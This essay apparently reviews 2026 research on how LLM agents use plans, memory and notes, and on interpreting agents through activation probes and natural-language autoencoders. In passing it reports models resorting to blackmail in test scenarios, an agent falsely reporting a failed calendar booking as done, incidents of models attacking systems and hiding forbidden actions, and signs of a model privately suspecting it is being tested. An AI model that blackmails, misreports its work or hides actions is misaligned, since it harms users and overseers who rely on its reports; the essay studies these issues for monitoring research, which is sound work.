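In both of these studies, the agent received its plan from outside. Such text may influence a model less than text it wrote itself. *Thought Branches* (2025) studied this by editing models' reasoning in scenarios where they could resort to blackmail. Sentences written by hand or taken from another model changed the rate of blackmail relatively little, while new sentences that the model generated itself sometimes reduced it to zero.

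*Knowing What to Solve Before How* (2026) describes an experiment that replaced part of a model's own text, though in mathematics instead of agent tasks. Qwen3-4B first wrote an analysis of the problem, then a plan and a solution. Replacing the analysis with an empty placeholder lowered the model's score only from 97.2 to 94.2, but replacing it with the analysis of a different problem lowered the score to 46.8. The model was clearly using the written analysis, although it could do nearly as well without one.

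Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, tested self-written plans in agents. They used three open models from 2026 (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B) on household tasks in ALFWorld, software repair in SWE-bench Verified, and two web benchmarks, Mind2Web and WebArena. The agent first chose one of four types of plan:

- Predefined: a fixed list of steps.
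- Sequential: a list that the agent can revise after each step.
- Hierarchical: goals divided into smaller goals.
- Search: several alternative plans, from which the agent selects one.

The agent then wrote a plan of that type and kept it in context while reasoning and acting in an ordinary loop. A program checked whether the agent completed every step in the stated order, allowing extra actions in between. For example, one agent planned to take a mug from a countertop, clean it and put it in the coffee machine. It had to visit two countertops to find the mug, but the extra visit didn't count against it.

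Depending on the model, the agents kept to their plans in 22% to 27% of runs on ALFWorld, 28% to 45% on Mind2Web, 12% to 25% on SWE-bench and 42% to 68% on WebArena.

Agents followed longer plans less often. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4-Flash kept to 36.7% of plans with four or five steps and 21.4% of those with six or seven. Much of this decline is to be expected, because a plan fails the check if the agent misses even one step. If every step has the same chance $q$ of being followed, an agent follows all $n$ steps with probability $q^n$. The shorter plans imply that $q$ is about 0.8, which predicts about 23% for the longer ones. This model may therefore have been just as faithful at each step of the longer plans. The other two models fell much further, to 9.5% and 4.8%, which this calculation can't explain.

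The check is rather unreliable. Two people judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs and agreed on 71% of them. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.35 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the program agreed with each of them about as well. Even people seem to find it hard to decide whether an agent has followed its plan.

The check also counts some permitted changes as failures. Sequential plans allow revision by definition, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose this type for most of the ALFWorld tasks. If it planned to look in the fridge for a tomato but saw one on the way, skipping the fridge would be sensible and allowed by the plan type it had chosen, but the check would still count the skipped step as a failure. The figures show that an agent's first plan is a poor guide to what it will do, which isn't quite the same as showing that agents break their commitments.

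### Making the software follow the plan

Oota and colleagues then gave the harness more control. For each type of plan they wrote an executor, a program that calls the network for one part of the plan at a time. The hierarchical executor, for example, divides the task into smaller goals and assigns each to a separate series of calls. The table gives the percentage of tasks that DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed. The last column shows the result of using the same type of plan for every task, for the type that did best.

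| Benchmark | No plan | Own plan, ordinary loop | Type the model chose, matching executor | Best single type, matching executor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 44.0 | 48.0 | 72.1 | 91.8 (search) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 38.4 | 36.0 | 41.5 | 44.2 (hierarchical) |
| WebArena | 45.5 | 47.2 | 46.0 | 58.0 (search) |
| Mind2Web | 5.8 | 3.8 | 5.1 | 5.7 (search) |

Adding a plan to the ordinary loop made little difference and sometimes hurt. Adding an executor matched to the plan helped greatly on ALFWorld and modestly on SWE-bench. The rise from 48% to 92% that Oota and colleagues emphasize requires knowing in advance that search is the best plan type for ALFWorld. When the model chose the type itself, it reached 72%. On the two web benchmarks, the model did no better with plan types it chose than with no plan.

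The search executor also has the unusual advantage of trying three or four plans, each from a fresh copy of the environment, with a judge picking the most promising result. An agent can't start again after an action it can't undo, such as emailing a customer. To check whether the extra attempts explained the gain, Oota and colleagues ran the plain loop three times on each ALFWorld task and used the same judge. This reached only 52.6%, so the extra attempts explain only a small part of the gain.

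A plan can be useful even if the agent doesn't finish it. On SWE-bench, hierarchical plans had about 14 steps, and the agent completed an average of two before it ran out of its allowance. These plans still produced the most successful repairs. Dividing up the work may itself have helped the agent.

When a harness has an executor, the written plan controls the order of the steps because the harness reads it and uses it to select the network's next prompt. The network has to carry out each step, but doesn't have to remember the plan or choose to follow it. In a harness without an executor, the network can depart from the same plan.

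### From one decision to the next

Agents are much more consistent over a single decision. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had models play poker and state their decision on a separate line before acting. The action contradicted the stated decision in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. When Wang's software instead tried to extract the decision from the models' free-form reasoning, the apparent mismatch rose to 22–26%, mainly because the reasoning mentioned several possible moves. Some gaps reported elsewhere between what agents say and do may also come from how researchers interpret the text.

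The models were less consistent in following rules they had written down. In one hand, Haiku estimated a 42% chance of winning and wrote that it should raise if this exceeded 16.7% by more than five points. It then decided to call instead, because the hand seemed marginal. Haiku misapplied its own rule in 13.9% of decisions, almost always by being too cautious. Telling it to apply the rule mechanically halved the rate. As with Devstral's workflow, a tendency probably learned in training conflicted with the written text, and Wang could use a prompt to change how often the model followed the text.

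A match between a stated decision and an action doesn't prove that the statement caused the action, since the network may have determined both beforehand. In their grid world, Okcu and colleagues interrupted GPT-OSS-20B at many points in its reasoning and made it choose a move. Its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. When the text contained an explicit decision, the preferred move had almost always stopped changing before it, typically about 520 tokens earlier.

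But the written reasoning could also change the model's choice. Okcu and colleagues added one sentence to the reasoning saying that the model's second choice was correct. The model switched to that move every time if it had given its original choice a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases even when that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed its preferred move only 9.6% of the time. A written decision can therefore affect what the model does even when the network had already selected a move.

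A plan's direct influence on the network may fade quickly as the agent acts. In *Plans Fade Fast*, Mehta and Datta (2026) asked the 2024 model Llama-3.1-70B to write a plan during ALFWorld tasks. They then replayed the same actions and observations with the plan deleted from the history, and measured how much the activations differed just before each action. On a scale where 0 means the activations point in the same direction, the difference fell from 0.453 at the first action after the plan to 0.110 at the second.

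This doesn't mean the agent had abandoned the plan. By the second action, both histories contained a thought and an action the agent had produced with the plan in its context, so they may have retained some of the plan's content. The histories also differed in length, which alone can change activations. In a smaller experiment with Qwen3-32B, the difference grew over time instead.

Mehta and Datta also reinserted the plan at later steps and found no benefit on 30 tasks, whereas reminders did help in SWE-agent. The two experiments used different models and very different tasks, so reminders may help only in some settings. In another test, they deleted all but the most recent messages, and success fell from 56.7% to 22.0%. Keeping the plan along with those messages didn't help (20.7%), so the agent evidently needed the record of what it had seen and done, which the plan didn't replace.

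### Compliance and the location of a plan

An agent can get a perfect compliance score because it follows the written plan, because it learned the same workflow in training, or because a harness enforces each step. To tell these apart, a researcher has to change the plan and see whether the actions change with it, as in the swap test.

Project-specific steps are better evidence that an agent is using its plan than steps most agents take anyway. In the date-parser example, rerunning the tests is weak evidence, because almost any coding agent does this after an edit. Regenerating the sample data is specific to this project. If the agent stops doing it when an experimenter removes it from the plan and the notes, the written text was controlling that step, regardless of the agent's overall score.

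Low compliance with a written plan is just as ambiguous. The agent may have revised the plan later in the scratchpad, found a shortcut, or made faulty tool calls, and none of these would show that its real plan was hidden in the activations. The most direct test would be to compare an unwritten plan inside the network with a conflicting written one, but none of these studies did this.

Most of these models are also small or fairly old by the standards of late 2026. The four that Liu and colleagues used are from 2025 or earlier, and two of the three that Oota and colleagues used have 35 billion parameters or fewer. Stronger models might follow long plans more reliably, but they might also depend less on those plans, because they can work out more before writing anything and have probably had more training on complete software tasks.

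## What only the agent's memory can hold

Devstral mostly kept to its usual workflow without a written plan, but a network can't reconstruct everything from its training. If a customer and an agent agreed on a $40 refund last week, neither the weights nor today's request contains that amount, so the agent needs a record of it.

In *When Does Memory Help?*, Mishra and Mishra (2026) measured how much agents depend on such records in customer support, IT operations and personal assistance. In one session, a simulated user mentioned a fact, such as an agreed refund, and told the agent not to act on it yet. A task in a later session required that fact, and a program checked that it appeared nowhere in the later session's inputs. Without memory, GPT-4.1-mini completed none of these tasks, but it completed 83% to 100% of the tasks that didn't depend on earlier sessions. With memory, it completed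 55% to 100% of the tasks that needed a single fact from an earlier session, depending on the type of memory and the kind of work.

We'd expect that an agent could lose facts that come from a user. It is less obvious that it could also lose something it made up itself.

### The missing word in Hangman

In Hangman, a host picks a secret word and shows a blank for each letter. The other player guesses letters, and the host fills them in wherever they occur. A reasoning model can pick a word in its private reasoning, but standard chat interfaces discard that reasoning before the next turn. In November 2025, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (*LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, 2026) tried the game with Gemini 3, whose interface displays a summary of its reasoning. The model chose "galaxy" and showed six blanks. When the player asked whether there was an A, the model said no, because by then its reasoning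 gave the word as "jungle".

They describe a whole class of tasks like this. Let $s$ be the secret, $x_t$ the user's message at turn $t$, and $H_{t-1}$ the public history, meaning everything both sides have said so far. The rules of the game fix the correct reply:

$$y_t = \mathcal{R}(s, H_{t-1}, x_t)$$

They then define three terms.

- A public-only agent draws each reply from a distribution $\pi(\cdot \mid H_{t-1}, x_t)$, so it has nothing to go on except the conversation.
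- An agent has hidden-state consistency if all its replies follow the rules for one fixed secret.
- It has public underdetermination if, until the game itself settles the secret, at least one other secret also fits the public history.

According to their theorem, no public-only agent can guarantee both consistency and underdetermination. To see why, suppose the board shows `_ a _ e` and the player has not yet guessed C, G, K or M. The conversation so far would be the same whether the secret is "cake" or "game". If the player now guesses K, the host must show `_ a k e` if the secret is "cake", but say that there is no K if it is "game".

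A public-only agent receives the same input in both games, so it has the same probability $p$ of showing the K. Consistency requires $p = 1$ if the secret is "cake" and $p = 0$ if it is "game", so no single value of $p$ works for both. An agent that answers at random, with $p = 0.5$, gets this guess wrong half the time whichever word it picked. The agent could avoid the problem by writing "cake" in the conversation, but then the public history would contain the secret.

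The general proof replaces "cake" and "game" with any two secrets that fit the history. It also requires a question whose correct reply differs between the two secrets. Hangman always has such a question, because the two words have the same length and must differ at some position that is still blank, so the player can guess the letter that one of them has there.

### An agent that always picks the same word

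The theorem's definitions allow an exception. Suppose an agent's weights make it use "cake" as its secret word in every game. All its replies follow the rules for "cake", and for most of the game other words fit the board too. This agent has both properties without any private memory. The proof doesn't cover this agent because it assumes that the same conversation could have occurred with "game" as the secret word, and this agent never uses "game".

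The secret can differ from game to game. An agent could always answer according to the alphabetically first word in a fixed dictionary that fits the board. Each reply agrees with that word, so that word remains the first that fits, and the agent never switches to another. Games with four blanks would have a different secret from games with six, and a more complicated rule could make the secret depend on the wording of the player's first message.

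The theorem therefore needs the further condition that two games with the same public history can have different secrets. They can if the agent picks its word at random. A network can repeat a calculation whenever it receives the same text, but it can't recover the result of a random choice that nobody recorded. Baldelli and colleagues recognize part of this, noting that a model without random sampling would always choose the same secret given the same prompt. Even with sampling, the models strongly favoured certain words, "planet" for GPT-OSS-120B and "python" for the smaller GPT-OSS-20B.

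The result also depends on the interface discarding the model's reasoning. If the harness saves the reasoning and loads it into the next call, the network can read the word it chose there, and the agent is no longer public-only. *Language Models Do Not Have Human-Like Working Memory* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) concludes more broadly that language models lack working memory. The Hangman theorem supports a narrower claim about what a network can do when the interface discards its reasoning.

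### Forking the game

*Multi-Turn Puzzles* (2025) includes a game of Twenty Questions in which the model answers the questions and loses if any answer contradicts an earlier one. The model can win without ever choosing a word, as long as it makes sure that some word fits all its answers.

Baldelli and colleagues used a stricter test. After four turns, they made several copies of the conversation. In one copy, they asked the agent to reveal its secret word. In each of the others, they asked whether the secret was a particular word, either the revealed word or another that fit the board. The agent passed only if it confirmed the revealed word, rejected the others, and had not named the secret earlier in the conversation.

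They also tested a medical version, in which the agent has a hidden condition in mind and a trainee doctor asks about symptoms. They ran 50 games for each combination of agent, task and model. The table gives the percentage of games each agent passed, first for Hangman and then for the medical task.

| Agent | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public conversation only | 2 / 2 | 12 / 26 | 4 / 12 | 12 / 14 |
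| Best of four retrieval memories | 6 / 4 | 14 / 50 | 6 / 20 | 8 / 28 |
| All private reasoning kept | 94 / 66 | 82 / 54 | 94 / 16 | 98 / 82 |
| Private notes, updated when the model chooses | 50 / 46 | 72 / 50 | 12 / 14 | 78 / 26 |
| Private notes, updated every turn by the harness | 76 / 70 | 98 / 96 | 92 / 18 | 100 / 56 |

The retrieval memories were existing products and research systems that save parts of a conversation and search them later. They did badly at Hangman because they saved the wrong things. One stored the player's wish to guess the letter H, but none of the examples that Baldelli and colleagues print contains the secret word. The private notes did contain it, and in one game they listed "puzzle", the guessed letters and the remaining lives. The notes usually took fewer than 100 tokens, about a tenth of what the full reasoning needed.

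Private memory wasn't always enough. Qwen3-32B passed only 16% of the medical games even with all its reasoning available, and it strongly tended to name the condition openly.

The theorem doesn't explain why the models without memory did so badly, either. An agent that followed the dictionary rule would pass every game of Hangman. But GPT-OSS-120B often confirmed several different words, and in the medical task it tended to deny every condition, including the one it revealed in another copy of the conversation. These models failed partly because they didn't settle on any rule for choosing a word. A stronger model might settle on a rule without writing it down, but if it picked at random, it would still need a record of its choice.

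When an agent picks a word at random and saves it in private notes, the word exists only in those notes between turns. A researcher with the weights and the public conversation could work out which words the model tends to pick, but not which one it picked this time. During the next call, the word is also in the context, and a probe could presumably read it from the activations.

Coding agents rarely depend on a secret like this, because most of their decisions leave traces. If the date-parser agent decides to swap day and month, its edit to `dates.py` shows the decision. But a fix it considered and rejected leaves no trace in the code. If the harness discards the reasoning, the agent might reject that fix again for the same reason on the next call, or might waste an hour trying it.

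### Information that stops guiding the agent

A record in memory is no use if the agent doesn't act on it. *Remember When It Matters* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, Meta AI, 2026) uses the term "behavioral state decay" for a problem in long tasks, where information that should affect the agent's next decision stops doing so, even though it may still be in the context. In one test, an airline customer claimed to have Gold status, and the agent paid compensation based on that claim even though a look-up had shown an ordinary membership.

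Their remedy is a second model, the memory agent, which runs alongside the one doing the task. At each step it sees the task description $x$, the last eight messages $w_t$ and a store of notes $B_{t-1}$. It first edits the notes and then decides on an intervention $i_t$, which is either a short reminder or nothing:

$$B_t \sim \pi_M^{\text{edit}}(\cdot \mid x, w_t, B_{t-1}), \qquad i_t \sim \pi_M^{\text{intervene}}(\cdot \mid x, w_t, B_t)$$

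The notes cover facts about the task, earlier attempts and their outcomes, and the memory agent's assessment of progress. If the memory agent writes a reminder, the harness adds it to the acting model's next context. In the airline case, the memory agent reminded the acting model to rely on the verified records.

Adding Claude Opus 4.6 as a memory agent raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate from 37.6% to 45.9% on 85 command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) and from 55.0% to 61.8% on 278 customer-service tasks (τ²-Bench). When Opus did the tasks itself, with another copy of Opus as the memory agent, the gains were only about 2.5 percentage points on each benchmark. On the command-line tasks, that gain amounts to two extra successes, which could easily be chance.

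Sonnet may have benefited from its memory, or just from a stronger model's advice. Wu and colleagues ran variants of the system on the customer-service tasks, and the results help separate these explanations.

| What Sonnet 4.5 received | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 55.0 |
| All the notes at every step | 58.6 |
| Reminders when the memory agent chose to give them | 61.2 |
| A reminder at every step | 61.5 |
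| Reminders from a memory agent without stored notes | 60.8 |

Without notes, the memory agent solved only about one fewer of the 278 tasks than the full version. Wu and colleagues prefer an average that weights the airline, retail and telecom groups equally, which puts the full version ahead by 64.3% to 61.0%. But that lead comes mostly from the 50 airline tasks, and the version without notes did clearly better in telecom. Much of the memory agent's gain could therefore have come from a second look at the recent conversation. The results still suggest that telling an agent which part of its stored information matters now is more useful than showing it everything.

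They also trained a smaller open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to act as the memory agent for a larger one. Before training, it slightly lowered the larger model's score on the training benchmark's test tasks. After training, it raised the larger model's success rate on Terminal-Bench from 37.6% to 41.1%, a gain of only three tasks. This gain can't be due to advice from a stronger model, because the memory agent is the smaller of the two.

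Mishra and Mishra counted how often agents use what they retrieve. Some of their tasks involved a fact that the user later changed. In 55 cases, a search of the memory returned the new value, and GPT-4.1-mini acted on it in only 30. The true number is probably higher, because the program that checked for the new value sometimes missed it when the agent had reformatted it. The search could also return the old value alongside the new one, with nothing to show which was more recent, so in some cases the agent may have relied on its memory but used the old value.

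### Outdated memory as a false world model

An agent that follows an outdated record acts on a false model of its world. This does harm, but it is also good evidence that the agent uses the record.

In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) ran what amounts to a swap test on memory, using six language models that worked with small calendar, task and mail services. In one test, a model scheduled a meeting by listing the participants in a field called "attendees". The service then renamed the field "guests" without notice, and the model had to schedule another meeting. The tool definition in its context now listed "guests", but DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote "attendees" again. The service accepted the request, ignored the unknown field and saved a meeting with no participants. The model told the user that it had scheduled the event.

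In other tests, the meaning of a number differed between versions of a service. For example, priority 1 might be the highest in one version and the lowest in the next. When the documentation gave only the number's range, models without earlier experience succeeded 63% of the time, because their default guess was often right. Models with experience of the current version succeeded every time, and models with experience of the other version only 23% of the time. The last two groups had the same network, final task and tools, so the difference between them must come from the record of the earlier task.

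In these tests the earlier task was still in the conversation. Xu and colleagues also started new sessions in which the model had only a notes file, retrieved notes or a saved script. In those sessions, replacing valid experience with outdated experience lowered success by 20 to 30 percentage points, compared with 53 when the experience stayed in the conversation. Models did worse with more practice on the old version, succeeding 46% of the time after one earlier task and 26% after ten.

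Sun and Zhang (2026), in *When Memory Lies*, gave agents a false record of the current state, whereas the calendar agents had a false rule about how their tools work. Sun and Zhang's agents crossed an 8-by-8 sheet of ice with holes in it, using a stored map with one entry per cell. After the map was made, the researchers opened some holes and closed others, so that about 14% of the entries were wrong. The prompt also contained a correct listing of the whole grid, so an agent could have ignored its map without losing any information.

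GPT-4o, a model from 2024, fell into a hole in 74.4% of runs with the outdated map and 28.0% with no map. When it first removed the entries it judged outdated, it fell in 31.6% of runs. It still had most of the map in its context, so the false entries caused the additional falls, not the extra text. Runs that ended in a hole lasted 8.5 steps on average, compared with 14.5 for successful crossings, which suggests that the agent walked straight into cells that its map listed as safe.

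Newer models did better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell in 49.6% of runs with the outdated map and 30.0% without it, GLM-5.1 in 21.6% and 1.6%, and Qwen3.6-Plus in 12.0% and 8.0%. In a variant where the ice changed during the crossing, GLM-5.1 did slightly better with the unfiltered map. How much an agent relies on a stored map over what it currently observes evidently depends heavily on the network.

Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, give a simple condition for when memory is worse than none. Let $\xi$ be the probability that the harness retrieves an outdated entry, $\eta$ the probability that the agent then follows it, and $b$ the benefit of the entries that are still correct. An append-only memory, which adds new entries but never removes old ones, does more harm than good if

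$$\xi\eta > b$$

If the harness retrieves an outdated entry in 60% of decisions and the agent follows it half the time, the correct entries have to raise success by at least 30 percentage points to make up for it.

In one of Zhou and colleagues' simulations, the right tool for a job changed without notice. After the change, the success rate was 21.0% with append-only memory, 30.9% with no memory and 95.0% with a system that withdraws an entry when new evidence contradicts it. In another, where a user's preferences changed, append-only memory scored 13.8% and no memory 83.7%. These results are little evidence about language models, because a fixed program made the decisions in both simulations, and the researchers effectively chose $\eta$ when they wrote it. They used a language model in only one test, where it answered questions about facts that later statements had replaced. DeepSeek-V4-Flash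 answered 58.3% correctly with an append-only memory and 89.0% when new facts replaced old ones. They don't report a score without memory for that test, so it can't show that outdated memory is worse than none. The experiments with calendars and ice do show that for language models.

Stored experience can make an agent faster or slower to adapt. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) counts how often agents call a command that has stopped working. Adding a persistent memory reduced these calls from 3.67 to 2.05 per task for Qwen 3.6 27B, but raised them from 2.38 to 2.76 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A memory can contain both the old command and the discovery that it has changed, and an agent benefits only if it uses the newer entry.

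Mishra and Mishra found that GPT-4.1-mini completed 75% to 100% of tasks with updated facts when its store replaced old values, compared with 35% to 70% when it searched a store that kept everything. This supports having agents overwrite their notes whenever something changes. But the model did at least as well with a full transcript as with the store that replaced old values, because the order of events in a transcript shows which value is the latest.

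However, a language model can damage its own notes by rewriting them. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) describes agents that repeatedly condensed their experience into general lessons. Each update rewrote the results of earlier ones, so small mistakes built up. In one case, an agent got worse at the same problems its notes were based on. Preventing it from rewriting existing entries raised its score by 6.8 points. Also hiding the old entries while it wrote new ones brought the total gain to 26.8 points.

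When the documentation was incomplete, the remedy that worked best for Xu and colleagues was to leave the memory unchanged and tell the models to read back what the service had saved before reporting that the task was done. The models still began by repeating the old request, but most then noticed the mistake and corrected it. Success rose from 23% to 69% with incomplete documentation and from 46% to 91% with complete documentation. The checking more than doubled the number of calls to the network.

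## Interpreting the network and interpreting the running agent

The calendar agent scheduled a meeting with no participants because it reused an old field name and the calendar service dropped the unknown field. Someone studying only the network might find out how it came to reuse the old name, but not why the meeting ended up empty.

Probes and circuits explain one call at a time, meaning how the network turned a context $c_t$ into an output $y_t$. A trajectory is many such calls joined by notes, tools and other software. For a given starting memory and environment, and tools that always respond to the same action in the same way, the probability of a run's outputs is

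$$p(y_1, \ldots, y_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(y_t \mid c_t), \qquad c_{t+1} = A\big(W(m_t, y_t, o_t)\big)$$

Research on the network explains the factors $p_\theta(y_t \mid c_t)$. The rules for writing to memory, $W$, and for assembling a context, $A$, connect one call to the next, so a researcher could understand every factor and still not know how a particular sentence got into the context.

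### Three calls and a full disk

Suppose the date-parser agent tries to regenerate the sample data on Monday and gets a "disk full" error, so it saves a warning not to regenerate the data until someone replaces the disk. On Wednesday the harness has the network shorten the notes file. On Thursday an engineer installs a bigger disk. On Friday, in a new session, the agent changes the parser again and finishes without regenerating the data.

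| Call | Relevant part of the context | What the network writes | Correct explanation of the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | "Disk full" error | "Don't regenerate sample data until the disk is replaced" | It connects the error with the command it just ran |
| Wednesday | Long notes file and a word limit | "Don't regenerate sample data" | It drops details to meet the limit |
| Friday | The short warning | A final message, with no command to regenerate the data | It follows the warning |

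All three explanations are correct. A circuit for Friday's call would lead back only as far as the words "Don't regenerate". But the agent left the sample data out of date because of a disk that is no longer in the machine, and the disk does not appear in Friday's context.

Better tools for reading Friday's activations wouldn't reveal what Monday's problem was. If it had been a slow machine or a licensing dispute, Wednesday's call could have produced the same short warning. Friday's context would then be identical, and so would the activations.

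Interpreting the network comes much closer to interpreting the running agent if the harness keeps everything in one unbroken transcript. Running the network once over that transcript essentially reproduces its activations from every earlier call, so a researcher could trace how an error on Monday affected the agent's actions on Friday. That method stops working when the harness shortens the text, discards it or starts a new session.

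### Reading activations before a tool call

Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, tried to read an agent's decisions about tools from its network before it acted. They asked whether the activations encode the need for a tool, which features and layers encode it most strongly, whether reading the activations exposes missed and unnecessary calls better than logs do, and whether the method still works over many steps and on a different benchmark.

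For each action in a recorded run, the method averages the activations over the last 32 tokens before the action. Sparse autoencoders at several layers convert these averages into features. One linear probe uses the features from all the layers to estimate whether the step needs a tool. A second probe rates the risk of the next tool action as low (e.g. looking something up), medium (e.g. writing a file) or high (e.g. sending an email or running a command). The training labels came from the correct next actions in an NVIDIA tool-use data set.

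For comparison, they trained dense probes, which read the activations directly. The table gives the percentage of steps each probe got right. The last column, calculated from their counts, is the score for always giving the most common answer.

| Question and model | Sparse features | Dense activations | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool needed? GPT-OSS-20B | 75.3 | 81.8 | 51.5 |
| Tool needed? Gemma 3 27B | 71.4 | 81.0 | 50.9 |
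| Risk level? GPT-OSS-20B | 90.3 | 94.0 | 88.8 |
| Risk level? Gemma 3 27B | 88.5 | 96.3 | 86.7 |

The dense probes did better throughout. Tatsat and Shater acknowledge this but still prefer sparse features because an auditor can inspect the ones that triggered a warning. The sparse risk probe is barely more accurate than always predicting "low", though for GPT-OSS-20B it identified 49 of the 69 high-risk actions.

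The top features for tool need are a little disappointing, because their labels, such as "numbers and numerical data" and "legal and formal language", describe a kind of request rather than a decision to call a tool. The probe may have learned that requests full of numbers usually need a tool. A classifier that reads only the text would have been a useful comparison. In one trading example, the risk probe rated all five actions as high risk, including two that only looked up an order and an account.

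The probe is most useful for detecting calls that the agent should have made but didn't, because these leave no entry in the log. In 760 replayed episodes, GPT-OSS-20B failed to use a tool on 34.2% of the steps that needed one, and the probe flagged about three quarters of these steps.

In the main test, however, the probe also flagged 74% of all the steps that needed a tool. It therefore probably detects that the task needs a tool, whether or not the network is about to call one. If so, this resembles value-policy dissociation, since the activations contain useful information that the agent doesn't act on. Only a little over half of the warnings about missing calls would be right if false alarms were as common in the replayed episodes as in the main test.

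Tatsat and Shater tested which features mattered by setting the highest-ranked ones to zero and rerunning the probe on ten steps per model. Zeroing ten features reversed four of the ten predictions for GPT-OSS-20B, while zeroing 200 reversed only one for Gemma. Zeroing random features had almost no effect. They note that this tests the probe, not the network's own decision.

The tool-need probe, applied to the second benchmark without retraining, was right on 87.7% of steps for GPT-OSS-20B and 77.7% for Gemma. Tatsat and Shater did not study memory or planning. A probe like theirs might flag the missing command in Friday's call, but it would not help anyone find Monday's disk error.

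### Why Anthropic changed its priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim to explain networks fully, by breaking them into understandable components and describing how these interact. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team now focuses on work likely to improve safety immediately or within about 18 months. A full explanation has proved difficult, and Anthropic needs answers about the models it already has.

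One reason is that models are doing more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only their text will catch fewer problems. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Anthropic also has to investigate incidents in which its models attacked real systems or tried to hide forbidden actions. These investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which parts of its context led to its decision. The three-call example requires something close to the second.

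Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes what went wrong with earlier attempts to map whole networks. Different teams mapped the same model and got different features. A feature that seemed to represent "God" might also respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no obvious connection. The maps generally did no better than simpler methods at practical jobs such as lie detection, much like the sparse features in the tool-use study. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) announced a similar move away from full reverse engineering a year before Anthropic did.

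Some researchers are now more hopeful about full accounts. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire claims that most neurons in large language models have one main function, and his preliminary estimate for Qwen3-32B is about 90%. thezvi, who discusses the claim in *I Can See Everything*, thinks the work is important but that some of the excitement about it was excessive. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that individual neurons can steer a model about as well as trained methods but usually detect harmful text less well than trained classifiers.

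Even if Cammarata is right, a complete description of every neuron would cover only what the network does with the text in its context. It would explain precisely why the network followed Friday's warning, but not how that warning got into the context.

### Turning activations into text

Translating activations into ordinary language has proved easier, and Lindsey says such tools are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to do this translation.

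They start with two copies of the model. The first receives an activation vector $h$ and writes a description $z$ of it. The second, cut off at the layer that $h$ came from, receives only the description and has to reproduce the vector. As Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* explains, nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so the researchers can't grade a description directly. They grade it by how well the second copy can reconstruct $h$ from it. If $\hat h$ is the reconstruction and $\bar h$ is the average activation, the score is

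$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar h\|^2}$$

This is the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the second copy always outputs the average and 1 if the reconstruction is perfect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on summaries of the text leading up to each activation, which gave a score of about 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised the score to between 0.6 and 0.8.

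They tested the method on the couplet about the carrot, this time with Claude Opus 4.6. The description of the activations at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, then converted both the original and the edited version back into activations. When they added the difference between the two to the network's activations, the second line could end with "a ferocious mouse". The edit worked about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd.

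The tool also helped diagnose a real problem in an early version of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The tool's descriptions of activations suggested that the network was treating the user as a native Russian speaker well before any Russian appeared in the output. This pointed the researchers to a cause outside the call, but they still had to search the training data to find it. They found faulty examples that paired prompts translated into English with untranslated replies.

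Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also searched the descriptions for signs that Claude suspected a test without saying so. They can't confirm that Claude really suspected one, but the signs were more common in test transcripts than in real use, and became rarer when the researchers made the tests more realistic.

Lindsey's team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A major weakness is that the descriptions contain made-up details. For example, the description for a text about a dynasty may name a king the text never mentions. Training probably does little to prevent this, because naming the wrong king from the right dynasty may still lead to nearly the right activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes and for claims that recur across neighbouring tokens. This method works better for forming a hypothesis than for deciding whether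 to block an action.

Other tools have narrower outputs. *LatentQA* trains a model to answer open-ended questions about activations. The Jacobian lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) improved in *Circuits Updates*, lists concepts that a network represents at its intermediate layers. These tools can translate only what is in the activations, so they too would miss what the agent stores on disk.

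### Five measurements of a whole run

*Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) measures the agent's trajectory. For each task, it gives the agent a profile of five scores between 0 and 1. Researchers calculate these scores from the agent's behaviour, partly by changing something in the task and comparing the runs.

| Criterion | What the agent should do | Example of a change |
|---|---|---|
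| Context sensitivity | Respond to relevant differences and ignore irrelevant ones | Reword the request without changing its meaning |
| Temporal continuity | Keep a consistent record and update it | Insert a fact that contradicts a later input |
| Multimodal coordination | Combine several sources or tools | Remove all but one tool |
| Adaptive interaction | Change its approach after a failure | Put different kinds of error into tool results |
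| Metacognitive monitoring | Notice and correct problems in its own progress | Set a task that can't be solved |

The first four correspond to control flow, memory, tools and planning. The last requires something that monitors the whole run, which Upreti and colleagues say most agent designs lack.

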